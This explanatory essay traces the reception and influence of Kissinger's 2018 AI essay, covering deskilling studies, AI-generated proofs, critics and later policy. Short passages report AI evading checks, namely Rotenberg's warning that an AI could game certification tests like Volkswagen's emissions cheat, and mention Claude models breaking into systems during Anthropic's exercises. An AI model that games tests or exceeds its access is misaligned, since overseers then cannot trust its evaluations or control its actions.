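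This result is more worrying than a few skipped fraction problems because it involves 19 experienced doctors and a measure that matters to patients. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing for another reason, such as the season. The study can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had become less vigilant because they expected a machine to catch what they missed. It also can't show whether they would recover with practice.

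The loss of skill also has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. Randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, particularly very small ones, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, though it is unclear how many deaths this prevents. A hospital that always uses AI may therefore still find more adenomas than it did before, even if its doctors get worse at finding them unaided. The lost skill would matter when the system failed, or when the AI missed something that a doctor who had stayed in practice would have seen.

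Kissinger's fear that AI would "diminish human competence" therefore has some support, but mostly over short periods. The results from Go players suggest that the outcome depends on whether people still have to perform without AI. Professionals know they will play their next opponent without KataGo, so they have a reason to understand what it shows them. The volunteers in Liu and colleagues' study had no such reason, and most asked for the answers.

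### Can anyone explain the answers?

Kissinger asked whether AI could give reasons for its choices "in a way that humans can understand". In Go, it still mostly can't. According to the forum post that quotes Lee, MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that even the top players don't understand all of AI's moves.

However, a program can be easier to learn from without giving reasons. Morse told Lantz that earlier Go programs showed only the chance of winning, whereas KataGo also estimates how many points a player is ahead. People judge the game by counting points, so players immediately found KataGo more useful for study, though they still had to work out for themselves why a move was worth the points.

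Mathematics is a better test, because a proof is supposed to contain its own explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of what computer scientists believed about which problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and asks whether some choice of true or false for every variable meets them all. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. Under the hypothesis, any method must take time that grows exponentially, though possibly at a slower rate than this. OpenAI's AI found a method whose time grows more slowly than exponentially.

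Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so people did not have to accept the result on the machine's authority, which was Kissinger's worry. Something similar happened in November, when an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

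Gamburd (2026), a mathematician at the City University of New York, is much gloomier in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. His subtitle includes a German coinage meaning roughly "twilight of the Enlightenment", close to Kissinger's own title. He wrote shortly after 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. Some ten thousand AI agents had produced the proof in 88 hours. It ran to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines of code that let a computer check every step, and there was no public report of anyone having read it all.

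Gamburd argues that the Enlightenment rested on a premise so obvious that people seldom stated it: something becomes known when a human mind sees why it is true. He accepts the use of computers in mathematics. In 1976 a computer checked nearly two thousand cases for the proof that four colours are enough for any map, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. An AI-assisted proof about fluids, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also passes his test, because Buckmaster was able to explain its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

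Gamburd fears a proof so long and tangled that nobody could follow it in a lifetime. He expects AI to produce such proofs before long, because its training rewards proofs that pass a computer's check, whether or not people can read them. This is a good argument about incentives, and developers would have to change the training to answer it. But OpenAI's fluid proof is not yet an example. Gamburd accepts that people can presumably read its 166 pages. He also accepts that the AI built its strategy on earlier human work, which should make the proof easier to follow than one that started from nothing.

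A harder test would use an AI that started with no human theory, as AlphaZero did in chess. Gamburd describes such a test, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, which would give an AI a famous conjecture but no outside data or theory and ask whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the AI to fail, because mathematicians reach such results by building theories, which they also use to understand and communicate the results. If he is wrong, people could know that important statements are true without knowing why, which is what Kissinger had in mind.

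The two quick successes may also give a slightly too optimistic picture. Experts rushed to understand those proofs because the problems were famous. Results that few people care about may go unread for years, and if AI produces enough of them, even proofs that people could follow may never be read.

Experts could follow the Aaronson-Ambainis proof without knowing what had happened inside the model that found it, much as they can follow a colleague's proof without knowing how the idea came to her. Kissinger's worry has held up better for the models themselves. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team was turning to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already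 uses such tools to monitor its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A partial account might still teach people something. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for ways to extract knowledge that only machines have, such as the idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee, and teach it to people.

The inability to fully explain an AI system matters less when people can check its answers another way. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a doctor can re-examine a growth that the AI has marked. But people couldn't check in this way whether Kissinger's driverless car, choosing between a grandparent and a child, had chosen rightly. They would therefore want to know how it decided, which researchers still can't fully explain.

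## How was the essay received, and what did it influence?

Many people read Kissinger's essay, but few of those who responded said much about AI misreading instructions. Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018) called it "much-read" that October and presented it as a warning that people might hand their thinking over to machines. Some of the half-dozen people Axios asked agreed. Daniel Weld, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, worried that human abilities "may atrophy". Others dismissed the essay because AI was so far from general intelligence, an objection that is weaker now.

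Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, argued that people should not rely blindly on autonomous systems, because people remain morally responsible whatever the machine does. This is sound advice, but it may be hard to follow once people are used to a machine's help, as the Polish doctors perhaps were.

### Games and insurance claims

Timothy Carone, who taught at the University of Notre Dame's business school, accused Kissinger of a "conflation error" in *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* (Carone, 2018), a post on Scientific American's blog network. He meant that Kissinger took AI's success at games as a sign of what it could do elsewhere.

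The rules of chess and Go never change, so a textbook from a century ago is still useful. Carone called such problems bounded. He illustrated unbounded problems by imagining chess with one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays. He argued that insurance claims and supply chains are unbounded because regulations, markets and technology keep changing and nobody can write down all the rules. For such problems, developers can only train an AI on huge amounts of data and hope that it works, and they may need a year or more to find out.

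This is a fair criticism of part of the essay. Kissinger went straight from AlphaZero's few hours of chess training to asking "where will AI be in five years?", as if progress elsewhere would be as fast. But not all his examples were games. He wrote that driving involves situations that are "impossible to anticipate and hence to program in advance", which is close to Carone's idea of an unbounded problem. Another of his examples, Tay, failed in ordinary conversation, which has no fixed rules.

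Kissinger's warning about context is stronger if Carone is right. A program that plays Go needs only the rules and the position on the board, but one that settles insurance claims needs a great deal of information that nobody has written down. Carone also conceded that finding out why an AI made a particular decision is very difficult. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, he noted, the self-driving car could provide data about its operation but not the reason for its actions.

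AI agents have since become much better at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Carone was therefore right that mastering games did not make AI competent at everything else, since agents still failed at almost all of this work nearly eight years after AlphaZero. He was also broadly right about the method, because the models behind these agents learned first from vast amounts of human writing. But the gap has shrunk so much in 13 months that it is no longer a good reason to dismiss fears of AI. Agents still fail on most of the projects, though we can't tell from the score alone whether they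 misread the client's brief or couldn't do the work.

### Kissinger's record and his argument

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, responded on Boing Boing on 18 May 2018, soon after the essay went online. Much of his post is about Kissinger himself. He called Kissinger a war criminal, citing Pinochet's coup in Chile, Pakistan's mass killings in what is now Bangladesh, and the secret bombing of Indochina.

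Doctorow described Kissinger's old doctrine as one in which the state gathers its cleverest people in secret rooms to decide who will live and who will die. Anyone who shares that view of Kissinger has a reason to distrust his proposal for a commission of "eminent thinkers", though the criticism doesn't show whether AI misinterprets instructions.

Doctorow thought the argument was "anodyne, poorly argued" and years out of date, since nearly everyone already agreed that the reasoning of machine-learning models is hard or impossible to follow. He was right that little of it was new, as Wiener's 1960 paper shows, but wrong to say that Kissinger expected robots to become "our overlords". Kissinger mentioned AI turning on its creators only to say that misread instructions were the more likely danger.

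His best point was about companies. He argued that executives who fear all-powerful machines have mistaken a metaphor about corporate power for a prediction. He wrote that programmers at a few near-monopolies can already upend people's lives with a few lines of code, and that the companies can use US computer fraud and copyright laws against outsiders who examine their algorithms. Kissinger said almost nothing about who owns AI, even though an AI that understands its owner's instructions perfectly can still do a lot of harm to everyone else.

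The Daily Star's *Kissinger's rise and fall of enlightenment*, a column by Imtiaz Hussain of Independent University, Bangladesh, is much kinder. It doesn't mention Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence, which Doctorow held against Kissinger. Hussain was interested in Kissinger as a "realist", someone who explains world politics by power and leaves little room for ethics. He found it striking that such a man now appealed to humanistic traditions, and that the essay didn't analyze rivalry between the great powers. Hussain suspected that Kissinger had not given up realism, and Kissinger's later writing suggests that Hussain was right.

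The philosopher Yuk Hui disputed the essay's title in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), arguing that modern technology carries Enlightenment rationality wherever it spreads, so AI continues the Enlightenment. He also linked Kissinger's gloom to the West's fading lead. Kissinger had written his undergraduate thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline, who complained in 1931 that "white" peoples had given away their technical knowledge. Hui asked why an essay about the end of the Enlightenment finished by urging the United States to make AI a national priority.

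Hui and Kissinger mean different things by the Enlightenment. Hui is right that AI is its latest stage if the Enlightenment is the worldwide spread of technical rationality. Kissinger meant people using their own reason to understand the world, which they could do less even as the technology spreads.

### The Mattis memo

Carone, writing in July 2018, was especially worried about Kissinger's influence because policymakers listen to a former secretary of state. By then, Defence Secretary James Mattis had already sent the essay to President Trump. Metz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?*, reported in The New York Times that Mattis sent it in May with a four-paragraph memo urging a national AI strategy. Mattis quoted the essay, which was already online, in the memo.

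Mattis warned in a memo that the United States was falling behind China, and asked for a presidential commission to help the country lead both in defence and in the wider "transformation of the human condition", as VentureBeat quoted him. Both the idea of a commission and the quoted phrase came from Kissinger, but Kissinger had used the phrase for what he expected governments to neglect in favour of security.

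It is hard to find anything the memo changed. According to MeriTalk, the White House announced its own AI committee, made up of government officials, on 10 May, nearly three weeks before Mattis wrote, so the committee can't have been a response to him. In June the Pentagon announced a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with plans to spend $1.7 billion over five years, but Metz's report doesn't connect it with the essay. Trump never appointed the commission that Kissinger and Mattis wanted.

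The evidence about the memo is also thin. VentureBeat and MeriTalk both relied on The New York Times, which had seen the document. In the opinion piece *Is machine learning the future of national security*, McWillie later called the memo "still unreleased".

### The commission Congress created

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through its annual defence act, and Kissinger's friend Schmidt became its chair. Kissinger's essay had called for a commission, but the plan for this one was older than the essay. Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, introduced the House bill, H.R. 5356, on 20 March 2018, as Gin (2018) reported at the time. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto proposed the same commission on 9 May, but their bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence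 Act of 2018* (2018).

The commission also had a different purpose. Under the House bill, it was to "comprehensively address the national security needs of the nation, including economic risk" (quoted in Doubleday, 2018, *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*), while Kissinger wanted thinkers who would above all relate AI to humanistic traditions. According to Gizmodo, Schmidt's first report called for closer ties between the military and private industry to counter threats from China and Russia. That is a reasonable subject for a national security commission, but Kissinger had said governments would study it anyway.

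The essay may still have helped a little. Mattis sent his memo while Congress was considering the bills, and Schmidt had attended Kissinger's seminars before he became the commission's chair, but neither fact shows that Kissinger changed the law or the commission's conclusions. Kissinger more clearly influenced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group that Schmidt founded after the commission ended. In a letter, its chair and chief executive credited Kissinger's foresight about AI with inspiring its work (SCSP).

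### Did Kissinger drop his warning about mistakes?

Kissinger kept writing about AI for the rest of his life, almost always with co-authors, and his tone soon changed. In 2018 he had neither proposed halting AI nor told people to get used to it. In *The Metamorphosis* (2019), he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that attempts to halt AI would "cede the future" to more courageous people, a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019). They used nearly the same line in *The Age of AI* (2021).

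The essay's philosophical worry reappeared in the 2021 book. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who reviewed the book for Project Syndicate, took its warning to be that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought the book had also lost the 2018 essay's warning that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people do. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, he praised the essay, quoted the warning, and wrote that "This sentiment is nowhere to be found" in the book. He left out the condition that begins Kissinger's sentence, "If AI learns exponentially faster than humans", which made the warning sound firmer than it was.

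He was also wrong about *The Age of AI*, in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that AI sometimes "makes errors even a child would avoid". They noted that trading algorithms, which react faster than any human, occasionally miscalculate in ways "potentially far beyond the worst human error". They even described a small specification problem, in which a developer trains a chess program on a simulator that overvalues the developer's favourite moves. The program learns to prefer those moves even if they work badly in real games.

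Rotenberg had a better case that Kissinger and his co-authors took such mistakes too calmly. In 2018 Kissinger doubted that programmers could write rules to limit such errors. By 2021 he and his co-authors were recommending that societies test and certify AI, much as they certify professionals. They weren't troubled that nobody could tell what an AI had learned, because people often can't explain what they have learned either. They added that failing to use an AI that outperforms people might come to seem "perverse or even negligent". Rotenberg answered that a smart AI could evade the checks, as Volkswagen did by making its cars comply with emissions rules only during tests.

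One of the book's reassurances is less convincing now. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that an AI can't take actions outside the limits of its code, and pointed out that AlphaZero never moved a pawn backwards. That is true of chess, but drawing comfort from it is Carone's conflation error in reverse. An AI agent with internet access isn't confined to a short list of legal moves, as the Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's exercises showed. Kissinger and his co-authors did at least say that they were describing AI "as of this writing".

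The book also predicted that people would give AI fewer specific instructions and more "ambiguous goals", and then ask it how to proceed. Missing context would then matter more, because the AI would have to work out much of what the person wanted.

### Back to nuclear weapons

Kissinger sounded more alarmed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In The Wall Street Journal the following February, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that the future held "an entirely novel element of mystery, risk and surprise" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*). In May 2023, when he was 99, Kissinger told CBS that he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons. He thought an AI arms race would be a "totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races people could develop plausible theories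 of how they might win.

Kissinger's last essay on the subject, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, came out that October. He wrote it with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, and its subtitle urges America and China to "work together to avert catastrophe". Kissinger's argument now centred on the great-power rivalry that Hussain had found missing in 2018.

*Genesis*, which Kissinger finished shortly before he died, followed in November 2024. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, found its discussion of how hostile states might cooperate the most interesting part. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie suggested an international body that could license and regulate facilities for producing AI. They also suggested that the United States and China agree on a protocol for managing the dangers together, and thought the world had a decade "at most" to get things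 right.

Reiss admired the book but doubted that either plan would work. He asked how the international body would punish violators and whether it would share AI's benefits with members that used the technology to suppress dissent. As for the protocol, the United States was already denying China its most advanced AI chips, and other countries might not accept a permanently subordinate position.

### How people remember the essay

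Since Kissinger's death, his admirers have mostly remembered him as someone who foresaw the rise of AI. RealClearWorld marked the first anniversary of his death with *Kissinger Foresaw the Power and Potential of AI* (2024). At a Harvard forum in December 2025, Allison said that Kissinger had seen AI as "another generation of a somewhat analogous problem" to nuclear weapons, according to Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*. That describes what Kissinger was saying in 2023 well, but the 2018 essay doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

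In September 2024 Michael Wollowski, a computer scientist at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana, prepared slides of thought-provoking extracts from Kissinger's essay for his students. He included the passages on Go, on AI making faster and bigger mistakes, and on conclusions that AI can't explain. He left out the passage on the chatbot Tay and the sentence about AI misinterpreting human instructions.
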